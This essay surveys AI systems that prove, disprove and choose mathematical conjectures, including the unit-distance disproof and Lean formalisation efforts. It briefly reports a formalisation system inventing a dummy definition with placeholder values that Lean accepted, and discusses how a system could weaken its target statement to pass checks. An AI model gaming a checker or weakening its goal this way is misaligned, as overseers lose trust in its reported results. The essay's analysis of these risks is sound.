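Pierre de Fermat wrote his claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and the statement hasn't changed since. The successful proof depended on elliptic curves, which have equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and on modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura, who weren't trying to prove Fermat's claim, began to develop the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a modular form.

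Gerhard Frey made the connection in the 1980s. Suppose that Fermat was wrong and $a^p + b^p = c^p$ for some positive whole numbers and a prime $p \geq 5$. Frey considered the elliptic curve

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p)$$

and argued that it would be too strange to be modular. Ken Ribet, building on work by Jean-Pierre Serre, proved this in 1986. So if every elliptic curve of the relevant class is modular, Frey's curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution to Fermat's equation. Wiles, with Taylor's help, proved modularity for that class, the semistable curves.

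In the cut rule's terms, $B$ is Fermat's Last Theorem and $A$ is the modularity of semistable elliptic curves. Mathematicians had worked on $B$ for three centuries before anyone formulated a suitable $A$, and those who did had other reasons. It is therefore unclear whether someone who cared only about Fermat's equation would ever have conjectured $A$, but this case does show that proving a given theorem can depend on earlier open-ended research. The AI agents that wrote the Lean proof in 2026 had access to all of that research.

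### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ such pairs. Shrinking the grid can give more. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, a point well inside a large grid has sixteen others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. Dividing all lengths by $\sqrt{65}$ turns these into unit distances and gives about $8n$ pairs. As the grid grew, Erdős chose numbers with more and more representations as a sum of two squares, and obtained $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for a constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that the best possible exponent also tends to 1.

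In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. The original proof gave no value for $\delta$, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. According to ScienceAlert, Sawin's construction gives more unit distances than the grid only from around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points.

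The model did not choose the question, which came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was testing it on. ScienceAlert reports minimal human intervention after the initial prompt. But a solver given an open question, rather than a statement to prove, must also decide whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. He found that a large majority of it went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture.

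The model's other important choice was to use number fields, which extend the rational numbers with roots of polynomials. Erdős's grid corresponds to one such field, the numbers $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. Sawin explains that any other fixed field gives Erdős's bound again, so trying a more complicated one, which seems a natural step, gives no hint that fields are worth pursuing. The model instead used an infinite sequence of fields whose degree, a measure of their size, grows without limit. Jacob Tsimerman had earlier looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he found that setting frightening because it is hard to keep one's intuition there.

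Alon and colleagues present a simplified proof that rests on two lemmas. The geometric one concerns a lattice, a regular array of points, in $f$ complex dimensions that contains at least $u^f$ vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and keeps only one complex coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. Each of the vectors then becomes a step of length 1 between many pairs of these points. The number of points is at most $P^f$ and the number of unit distances is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}Q^f$, where $P$ and $Q$ do not depend on $f$. If $Q > P$, then as $f$ grows the number of unit distances exceeds the number of points raised to some fixed power greater than 1. The condition $Q > P$ holds when $u > 36v/\pi$, where $v$ limits how skewed the lattice is.

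The other lemma supplies the special vectors. It considers a large number of products of prime ideals, which play the role of prime numbers in a number field $K$. These products fall into $h(K)$ classes. When there are many more products than classes, many must share a class, and comparing those gives numbers of absolute value 1. If the products use $s$ pairs of primes, with exponents up to $k_1, \dots, k_s$, there are at least

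$$\frac{(k_1+1)(k_2+1)\cdots(k_s+1)}{h(K)}$$

such numbers. Earlier work by Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of fields in which $v$ stays bounded and $h(K)$ grows slowly enough. So the existence of these fields was not new. Alon and colleagues identify the two lemmas as the novel part, and the one about prime ideals has nothing to do with points in the plane until someone combines it with the other.

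The mathematicians differed over how inventive this was. Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he was relieved that the result was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things than finding the major new idea he thought a proof would need. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty roughly by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here a few hints might help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers acknowledges that his measure is informal, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

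Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble that team. Thomas Bloom stresses that the model kept following a path people would have dismissed, and notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Some evidence suggests that the route is not unique to one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central approach over fifteen rounds, without internet access. However, its operators already knew that a counterexample existed, and its output was a draft. These accounts support the view that a machine can find an unexpected route to a given target using known tools. They are weaker evidence about whether it could have developed the number theory it drew on.

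### Bad definitions in proofs and in targets

The disproof also has a fixed formal version. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, states it in Lean as

$$\exists\,\delta > 0\;\;\forall N\;\;\exists\, n \geq N\;\;\exists\, P \subset \mathbb{R}^2:\quad |P| = n \,\wedge\, \nu(P) \geq n^{1+\delta},$$

where $\nu(P)$ is the number of pairs in $P$ at distance 1. Morrison specifies that "distance" means ordinary Euclidean distance, and not the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. With the latter, the problem would be trivial. Put half the points on the left edge of a unit square and half on the right, and every left point is at distance 1 from every right one, which gives $n^2/4$ pairs. Lean would accept the proof, and it would have nothing to do with Erdős's question.

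A bad definition inside the proof does less harm, because as long as the target theorem does not depend on it, it can waste time but cannot change what the theorem means. When *LeanMarathon* tried to formalise the disproof, Mathlib lacked most of the number theory it needed, so the system invented a dummy definition of a number field and filled in placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, but later steps needed real number fields, and the run stalled before reaching the target. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formalisation that did reach the main theorem, in 14,831 lines of Lean, by taking two earlier results as given. People checked the statements of both against the original sources.

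### Rethlas and Archon

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear record of a machine choosing and abandoning subgoals. One system, Rethlas, looks for a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a second, Archon, turns the proof into Lean.

Ju and colleagues gave Rethlas a question that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014 about rings, which are structures with addition and multiplication. An ideal of a ring is a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring, like the even numbers among the integers. The rings in Anderson's question have a single largest ideal $\mathfrak{m}$. Such a ring is quasi-complete if, for every shrinking sequence of ideals $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ and every $k$, some $A_s$ satisfies

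$$A_s \subseteq \Big(\bigcap_n A_n\Big) + \mathfrak{m}^k.$$

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for the sequences whose intersection is zero. Anderson asked whether the weaker property implies the stronger one.

Rethlas first searched the literature and found an easier sufficient condition for a counterexample. It needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that was not weakly quasi-complete. A quotient is a simpler ring formed by treating some elements as zero. Rethlas drafted three plans for constructing such a ring. Plan A was to extend a ring already known to lack the property. Plan B was to construct a ring with a controlled completion (a larger ring that fills in limits, as the real numbers do for the rationals) and then choose a quotient that lacked the property. Plan C was to combine a ring that had the property with one that didn't.

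Rethlas made no clear progress on plans A and C, but while working on them it found a theorem by Jensen that characterises which rings can be completions of the sort it needed. It then replaced plan B with a more specific plan D, based on the ring $\mathbb{C}x,y,z/(x^2 - yz)$, and completed the counterexample. The whole process took about 45 minutes. A separate verification agent, also a language model, had to accept the proof before Rethlas could stop.

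Archon then spent about 80 hours writing roughly 19,000 lines of Lean. In Archon, a planning agent sets tasks and a Lean agent carries them out. Ju and colleagues introduced this split because a single agent became less persistent after a long record of failed attempts. The planner starts afresh and can suggest a different approach. People downloaded some papers for Archon but gave it no mathematical help in the main run. Comparator confirmed that the finished proof matched a statement that people had reviewed.

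In a side experiment, Ju and colleagues restarted Archon from a point where three gaps remained, once with a human proof outline and once without. It took 2 hours 12 minutes with the outline and 3 hours 43 minutes without. Even with the outline, Archon kept to its own route and used only the suggested intermediate results that were useful there. One comparison can't show how much human help usually matters, but it illustrates how freely a system can change its subgoals while the target stays the same.

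### Choosing means and choosing ends

A solver keeps a subgoal because it serves the target, and has reason to drop it when it no longer does. In open-ended research, the researcher may also drop or replace the target. One can write the difference roughly as follows. Let $T$ be a target and $M$ the lemmas and definitions that a solver tries. In given-theorem proving, $T$ is fixed and the solver looks for an $M$ that makes

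$$\Pr(\text{the checker accepts a proof of } T \mid M)$$

as high as possible. If the solver could choose $T$ as well, this would be a useless standard, because the best choice would be something like $0 = 0$. Open-ended research therefore needs a further standard for which theorems are worth having.

The same statement can be a means for one person and an end for another. Wiles needed modularity only for semistable elliptic curves to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians also cared about modularity itself, so Breuil, Conrad, Diamond and Taylor went on to prove it for all elliptic curves with rational coefficients by 2001. Rethlas abandoned plans A and C because they didn't help with Anderson's question, but a mathematician might have found one of those constructions interesting and studied it instead. AlphaProof's practice variants were also a means to prove a given theorem.

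One might object that the distinction matters little for hard targets, because reaching them, like open-ended research, requires judging which lemmas are promising, inventing useful concepts and recognising when an approach has failed. Fermat's Last Theorem supports this objection, and so does Daniel Litt's description of his field in the remarks on the unit-distance disproof. He says well-known open problems in algebraic and arithmetic geometry usually need new theory rather than a clever argument, and that many people there work on long research programmes instead of single problems. A machine might have to develop a good deal of theory to settle such problems.

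The objection is probably right about the skills, at least for the hardest targets. But proving a given theorem is finished once there is a proof, however ugly its lemmas are, and choosing what to prove has no comparable endpoint. So people checking a machine's work on a given theorem can ignore its taste in lemmas and look at the theorem it proved, but if the machine chose the theorem, they also have to judge its taste.

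A search with a stopping condition may still never stop. If the target is false or has no proof from the accepted axioms, the checker will never accept one, so someone has to set a limit on time or money. Failed searches often give people reasons to change the target. In another of Ju and colleagues' cases, in $p$-adic Hodge theory, mathematicians proposed conjectures and Rethlas proved them. It also showed that one assumption was unnecessary, replaced a vague condition with an explicit one, and found a counterexample when a different condition was removed. People still decided what to investigate, but Rethlas's results changed which theorem was worth stating.

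A machine that was given a theorem to prove may still be able to choose its own. In a footnote to his remarks on the unit-distance problem, Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions too.

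## Systems that choose which statements to prove

Making conjectures involves generating candidate statements, discarding those that are false, known or trivial, and selecting the ones worth someone's time.

For example, let $\Delta$ be the largest number of edges at any vertex of a graph, and let $\alpha$ be the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. A program can compute both numbers for thousands of graphs and look for inequalities that always hold. It might propose $\alpha \geq \Delta$, which is true for every star and every path but false for a triangle, where $\Delta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$. Restricting the claim to graphs without triangles makes it true, because an edge between two neighbours of a vertex would complete a triangle, so the neighbours have no edges between them. With such a short proof, the result is more of an exercise than a discovery, but the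 computed values don't show how easy it is to prove.

The same program could then propose $\alpha \geq \Delta - 1$, $\alpha \geq \Delta - 2$ and so on. *AutoGraphForge* (2026), a paper on a system for graph conjectures, warns of an "avalanche of triviality". It also warns that an inequality is only as trustworthy as the stored graphs and the code that computes their properties. When such a system appears to refute a well-established conjecture, the cause is almost always a bug in that code.

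### Two early programs

Douglas Lenat's AM, described in his 1976 Stanford thesis, began with about 100 elementary concepts and about 250 hand-written rules for varying concepts, looking for patterns in examples and scoring how interesting each possible task was. AM always worked on the task with the highest score. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it could not prove anything. Lenat's rules defined what counted as interesting, and Lenat himself picked out the notable results from a much larger output.

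In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston began Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities between properties of graphs and tested them on stored examples. A later version kept a new lower bound only if it was sharper than every earlier one for at least one stored graph. This rule removes $\alpha \geq \Delta - 1$ once the program has $\alpha \geq \Delta$. Fajtlowicz circulated the remaining conjectures, and mathematicians decided which ones to work on. In 1988, Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between vertices in a connected graph is at most $\alpha$.

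Another of Graffiti's questions interested Paul Erdős, and in 1989 he and William Staton made a related conjecture linking prime numbers to the Riemann zeta function. In *AI system 'Theo Conjecture' solves 35-year-old math conjecture* (2026), the company FirstPrinciples announced that its own system had proved the conjecture and found a second term that nobody had noticed. Randy Davila, who built the system, chose the conjecture for it to work on.

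### Learning by self-play

In self-play, one part of a system proposes statements and another tries to prove them. The aim is to give the prover a steady supply of practice problems at the right difficulty. A prover learns little from statements it always proves and cannot learn from statements it never proves, as happened with the hardest Olympiad problems AlphaProof faced.

Minimo, which Poesia, Broman, Haber and Goodman introduced in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), starts with only the axioms of a small area and a language model not trained on any human mathematics. The model writes a conjecture one symbol at a time, while a program blocks any symbol that would make the statement ill-formed. The same model then guides the search for a proof. If the search succeeds, Minimo adds up the log probabilities of the proof's steps, as GPT-f does to rank unfinished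 proofs, and reverses the sign to get the conjecture's difficulty. A high value means that the model assigned low probabilities to the steps. Minimo labels each conjecture as unproved or by the difficulty of its proof, trains the model on the labelled conjectures, and then prompts it for hard ones in the next round. As the prover improves, it assigns higher probabilities to the same steps, so a conjecture that once counted as hard becomes easy. Failed searches also provide training data, because they often prove other statements along the way, which Minimo relabels as if they had been the targets.

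Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Over successive rounds, it produced provable conjectures that were harder, as measured by the untrained model. It also got better at proving human-written theorems in logic and arithmetic.

Dong and Ma's STP (2025) applies self-play to a large language model that already knows a good deal of mathematics. Its conjecturer takes a known theorem and writes a related statement in Lean, and its prover then makes several independent attempts. If $k$ of $N$ attempts at a conjecture $c$ succeed, its pass rate is $\hat p(c) = k/N$. The conjecturer learns from statements that the prover can only just prove, which amounts to the reward

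$$R(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < \hat p(c) \leq \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

for some low threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of one quarter and sixteen attempts, for example, a conjecture earns the reward if between one and four attempts succeed. A false conjecture earns nothing, and neither does a true one far beyond the prover's ability. The reward doesn't distinguish between them.

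With self-play, STP proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-style problems in Lean. The previous best, 13.2 per cent, came from a method that repeatedly trains a prover on its own successful proofs of existing statements. STP also proved 65.0 per cent of the competition problems in the miniF2F test set, with 3,200 attempts at each. It solved only 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, whereas h1 solved almost the whole benchmark the following year.

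In both systems, the machine chooses the conjectures, but people set the rule that scores them. A complicated inequality with arbitrary coefficients can earn the full reward if it is difficult enough, even if no mathematician would care about it. This doesn't matter for training, because the conjectures are exercises, and Dong and Ma measured success on problems that people had written. STP's gain is good evidence that a machine can judge which conjectures will usefully challenge a prover, but this is a much narrower skill than judging which results are worth knowing.

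### Searching the literature for questions

Mathematicians have published far more questions than they have time to answer. Techno-Science describes FAR, a system that takes a field of study and searches its literature for open problems. One trial of FAR covered combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and discrete structures.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers at the start | 51,110 |
| Papers in the chosen field | 5,245 |
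| Conjectures and possible open problems in them | 6,453 |
| Problems left after FAR checked whether they were still open | 4,717 |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 |
| Results that FAR selected as interesting | 77 |
| Results that FAR's authors examined themselves | 15 |

All fifteen were correct, although someone had obtained one of them a few months earlier and FAR's searches had missed it. The authors chose to examine the results they found particularly interesting, so the fifteen may not be typical of the 77. If they were a random sample, their all being correct would suggest that at least about four-fifths of the 77 were correct.

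FAR attempted every problem that passed its check and only then selected results for interest. A human mathematician usually has to choose a problem before spending months on it, with little idea of what the answer will look like. That choice matters less when attempting a proof takes little effort. Selection is also easier, because the system can assess a finished result instead of guessing where a question will lead. FAR's trial therefore gives little evidence about whether a machine can pick a promising question in advance.

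### Changing the statement during the work

Sometimes the original question is too vague to prove, or a failed proof shows that it needs another condition. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a system that can revise a conjecture as it tries to prove it. A person gives PACE a research request, $T_0$, which sets the subject and what would count as completing the work. PACE then develops a candidate statement $q$ together with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of supporting claims that would prove it. When something goes wrong, PACE can make one of three changes:

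$$(q, \mathcal{H}) \longrightarrow \begin{cases} (q, \mathcal{H}') & \text{repair the argument,} \\ (q', \mathcal{H}_{q'}) & \text{revise the statement,} \\ (q_1, \mathcal{H}_{q_1}),\ (q_2, \mathcal{H}_{q_2}) & \text{split the problem in two.} \end{cases}$$

If a supporting claim turns out to be false, the candidate may still be true, so PACE looks for another argument. If the candidate itself has a counterexample, PACE has to change the candidate. After any revision, it checks which of its earlier results still apply.

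One case concerned the number of steps an algorithm needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value of a function. The candidate was a bound proportional to $R\sqrt{L/\varepsilon}$, where $R$ bounds the starting distance from a lowest point and $L$ measures curvature. PACE's first argument assumed that the curvature never exceeds a fixed multiple of $L$. PACE then found a function whose curvature grows exponentially, which ruled out the argument but not the candidate. It was still true that the curvature is at most $e^{L_1\rho}L$ within distance $\rho$ of a lowest point, where $L_1$ is a constant that limits how fast the curvature can grow. PACE showed that the algorithm's path stays under enough control to use this fact, and obtained an error of at most $2e^{1+L_1R}LR^2/(N+1)^2$ after $N$ steps. For this to be below $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

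$$N + 1 \;\geq\; \sqrt{2e^{1+L_1R}}\cdot R\sqrt{L/\varepsilon}.$$

The extra factor is about 4 if $L_1R = 1$ and about 350 if $L_1R = 10$. So the bound has the desired form only when $L_1R$ stays below a fixed constant, and PACE kept that condition in its final theorem.

A system that can change the statement it has to prove could make any task easy by weakening that statement. PACE guards against this by having two separate reviewing agents compare the finished theorem with $T_0$. If the theorem covers only part of the request, PACE keeps the rest on its list of unfinished work. The person who writes $T_0$ therefore still sets the goal, and PACE chooses the exact theorem to prove within it.

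Miao and colleagues tested PACE on 51 published theorems in applied mathematics, mostly about optimization, with 331 hidden checkpoints for partial credit. PACE completed 20 of the proofs and scored 75.16 overall. These theorems had fixed statements, so the score mainly measures proving. They tested revision on six open problems, where PACE obtained conditional results and higher review scores than the systems it was compared with. Six problems are too few to establish how well it chooses its revisions.

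Several of the same researchers built MECA (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that produces questions for others to answer. It starts from published papers or a broad open problem. A validator first rejects proposals that restate a known result, follow directly from one or only change a parameter. MECA then fixes a research boundary: the object of study, the permitted assumptions, the source material and the simplifications that would remove the intended difficulty. Within this boundary, "explorer" agents revise the proposal and look for partial arguments for or against it, while "critic" agents check their work.

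Long and colleagues call these partial arguments mechanisms. MECA records each mechanism $m$ as

$$m = (\mathrm{Req}(m),\ \mathrm{Prov}(m),\ \mathrm{Gap}(m)),$$

that is, what the argument requires, what it proves, and what someone still has to show before it applies. In one example, two versions of an optimization step start from the same point, and the aim is to show that they land close together. The argument works if both land inside a region where the curvature is well behaved. That they do so is the gap, and another mechanism may fill it, for instance by showing that the steps are short.

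MECA sends a candidate back for more work if its mechanisms establish too little. If the mechanisms seem to settle the whole question, MECA sets the candidate aside for verification, since the question may no longer be open. The remaining candidates each have a substantial partial argument and one to three precise gaps, and a final agent challenges them before MECA accepts them. This procedure sensibly favours questions on which some progress is possible, but it may exclude questions that nobody yet knows how to approach.

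Long and colleagues tested whether MECA and a simpler system, which writes a conjecture and then revises it, could reconstruct the conclusions of published papers without seeing the papers. Recovering a published conclusion is some evidence of good judgement, because people once thought that conclusion worth proving. But the researchers chose the source material with the target conclusion in mind, which narrowed the search in advance. They also had MECA write 100 new problems and ran automated provers to try to prove or refute them. They conclude that the problems are well specified, worth researching and still hard for current provers. The provers' results can confirm the difficulty, but the claim that the problems are worth researching rests on the assessors' judgement.

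### Extending known theorems

In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) have an agent study how earlier theorems led to later ones. The agent starts with one "seed" paper and follows citations in both directions. It builds a graph in which each node is a theorem, divided into its setting, hypotheses and conclusion, and each edge records what changed from one theorem to the next and the new idea that made the change possible. For example, an edge would link Wiles's theorem on semistable elliptic curves to the later theorem covering all elliptic curves with rational coefficients, and would record that the semistable condition was removed. When the agent sees a pattern in such changes, it proposes a next step and searches for papers that already contain it. It then submits one conjecture.

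The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same model (Claude Opus 5.5), tools and limits of $7 and one hour, but no instructions to build a graph. Both agents received the same 30 seed papers. Three language models from different companies compared each pair of conjectures twice, once in each order, and a model's preference counted only if it was the same both times. The graph agent won 50 of these 90 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 11.

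That is 63 per cent when ties are left out. A share that large would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.02$) if all the judgements were independent, but three models judged each pair, and their judgements may well be correlated. When Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each seed paper once, the share was again 63 per cent but the $p$-value was 0.13, which is weak evidence. A mathematician who had written twelve of the seed papers also compared the conjectures without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the graph agent's for eight of the twelve. Tossing a coin for each paper would give a split at least that uneven about 39 per cent of the time.

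The models judged the graph agent's conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful. They judged the other agent's more plausible, by 84 to 39. One pair of conjectures shows how this can happen. In Wythoff Nim, two players take tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The positions in which the player to move loses follow a pattern based on the golden ratio $\phi$:

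$$(\lfloor n\phi \rfloor, \lfloor n\phi^2 \rfloor) = (1,2),\ (3,5),\ (4,7),\ (6,10),\ \dots$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The seed paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the later losing positions eventually follow the old pattern, except for a few, after a shift by whole numbers.

Both agents asked whether this holds for a larger family of games called $m$-Wythoff Nim and found that whole-number shifts didn't fit. The agent without a graph concluded that the result was special to the ordinary game. It tested 406 ways of relabelling a rectangle of positions and proposed a refinement for that game. The graph agent followed references to a 2009 paper by Urban Larsson, which found fractional shifts for some alterations of games in the larger family. The agent then conjectured that, with few exceptions, every finite alteration of every game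 in the family produces such shifts, and it checked its formula against Larsson's results and random examples. The judges preferred this conjecture, which is a natural generalisation and the bolder claim, but nobody has proved it or any other conjecture from the experiment.

It is less clear how much the graph itself helps. When two agents had the same papers and only one built a graph, the judges preferred the graph builder's conjecture in 25 comparisons and the other agent's in 18, with 13 ties. In a smaller test against agents that had the same theorems without the connections, agents with the full graph won 6 comparisons and lost 4, with 8 ties. These differences are too small to rule out chance. The method also looks for extensions of known theorems, so Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unexpected phenomena and connections between distant fields, such as Frey's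 link between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves.

### The problems behind OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 is the largest body of machine-written mathematics so far, but the model appears to have answered questions given to it rather than run its own research programme. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) also reports that OpenAI submitted the problems to the model. Neither account identifies who compiled the list or whether another model helped to find or word the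 problems.

According to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026), OpenAI's employees then selected the results they considered especially important and grouped them into families. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that the company chose which results were significant enough to publish. So the model may have chosen how to attack each problem, and perhaps which companion results to prove, but people made the final decision about which results were interesting.

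The prompts could help show how much of each question came from people. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI estimated the computation and summarized some of the reasoning, but did not publish the prompts.

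Selection by people doesn't guarantee that the results are correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a proof-checking agent built by Liu and collaborators, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints they report on. Liu does not present the eleven as a random sample, and a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake.

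### Judging what is interesting

The work divides up differently in each case.

| System | Source of candidates | How weak candidates drop out | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Rules applied to known concepts | Tests on examples | Lenat's scoring rules, then Lenat |
| Graffiti | A program comparing graph properties | Counterexamples and a sharpness rule | Mathematicians |
| Minimo and STP | A language model | Failed or easy proofs | A fixed rule that favours difficulty |
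| FAR | Published papers | Searches and AI reviewers | FAR, then its authors |
| PACE | A model, within a person's request | Proof attempts and counterexamples | The model, subject to review against the request |
| MECA | Models using papers or open problems | Critic agents | Models applying written criteria |
| Theorem-graph agent | A model, from a seed paper that people chose | Literature search and calculation | The model, then model and human judges |
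| OpenAI's October release | A list of about 4,000 problems | Failed attempts and later corrections | OpenAI's staff |

Programs can do much of the first two jobs, generating and discarding statements. For the third, judging interest, people usually have to substitute something that a program can measure or a language model can rate. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) observes that interestingness can be "very hard to spot and impossible to define", especially for new ideas, so it tests its system on a problem where this difficulty doesn't arise.

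The substitutes all fail in obvious ways. A statement can be hard to prove because its details are arbitrary, or new because nobody had a reason to write it down. Fame is also an unreliable guide. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the famous Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps. The counterexample settles the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about dimension two, where it is still open.

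A system's choice of problems could be judged by comparing it with experts' choices. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that Thomas Bloom chose from 652 open Erdős problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them and four other AI systems solved none. These results measure the systems' ability to prove what Bloom selected. To test their judgement, one could give them all 652 problems and compare their choices with those of several mathematicians. This would still only measure agreement with current taste, about which mathematicians disagree.

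The comparison by Kambhamettu and colleagues is closer to such a test. A majority of their three model judges agreed with the mathematician's preference on nine of the twelve papers, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This suggests that models can sometimes identify which of two conjectures an expert will prefer. But choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than finding a good question in an open field. Model judges may also favour conjectures that merely sound ambitious, as the researchers acknowledge.

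The value of a conjecture may also take decades to emerge, as it did with the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. No experiment can yet show whether conjectures written in 2026 will be useful decades from now.

Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest training future systems on combined feedback from counterexample searches, proof attempts, novelty checks and expert preferences. They warn that rewarding only provability may produce routine consequences, and rewarding only ambition may produce implausible claims. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each signal, which would affect what mathematics the system pursued.

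## Choosing definitions and research directions

Conjectures are stated in terms of definitions, which somebody also has to choose. A proof checker such as Lean is little help with this choice because a definition is neither true nor false. Lean checks only that the definition is well formed, for instance that it doesn't try to add a number to a graph. If someone defines a number as "sprime" when it is prime or equal to 12, Lean will accept the definition and a proof that every sprime number above 12 is odd, but neither is useful.

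Mathematicians also choose which definitions to use. Many once counted 1 as a prime number. Under that definition, $6 = 2 \times 3 = 1 \times 2 \times 3 = 1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 3$, so the theorem that every number has only one factorisation into primes needs an exception for 1. Today's definition excludes 1. Lean would accept either definition, but mathematicians prefer the modern one because it makes this theorem and many others simpler.

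### Lakatos's polyhedra

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the best-known study of how mathematicians revise a definition. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) describes imaginary students who want to classify polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. They count vertices ($V$), edges ($E$) and faces ($F$), and notice that $V - E + F = 2$ in every case they try. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$.

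Leonhard Euler found this formula in 1750, and Lakatos thinks the key was Euler's choice of concepts. Over a century earlier, René Descartes had recorded that the faces of a polyhedron have $2F + 2V - 4$ corners in total, and that this total is twice the number of edges. A cube, for example, has six faces with four corners each, for a total of 24, and it has 12 edges. Setting $2F + 2V - 4$ equal to twice the number of edges gives Euler's formula. According to Lakatos, Descartes saw no point in this step because he still thought in terms of angles and faces. Euler treated edges as basic objects and had to coin a term for them.

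The teacher in the dialogue then offers a proof. If we imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard, so that $V - E + F$ should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. Next we remove triangles from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle gives $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

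A square picture frame is a counterexample. If its corners are mitred, the front and back each consist of four pieces that meet along diagonal joints. The frame then has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$. The proof fails at its first step because a rubber frame with one face cut out can't be stretched flat without tearing. If the frame has no joints and the ring-shaped front and back each count as a face, the count is $16 - 24 + 10 = 2$ and the formula seems to hold again. So the class has to decide what a face is as well as what a polyhedron is.

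The students could abandon the conjecture. They could also narrow the meaning of "polyhedron" to exclude the frame, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, or retreat to a safe class such as solids without dents or holes. They could turn the step that failed into a condition, so that the theorem covers only polyhedra that flatten in the way the proof requires. Or they could keep the frame and change the theorem to

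$$V - E + F = 2 - 2g,$$

where $g$ is the number of holes through the solid and no face is a ring. The cube has $g = 0$ and the frame has $g = 1$. A frame with two openings gives $-2$.

Each of these revisions produces a theorem that Lean could check, but they lead to different mathematics. The narrow definition leads naturally to questions about particular families of solids. The formula with $g$ doesn't depend on flat faces or straight edges, because bending the surface changes none of the numbers. It therefore leads to questions about surfaces of any shape and about similar numbers in higher dimensions. Those questions became part of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending.

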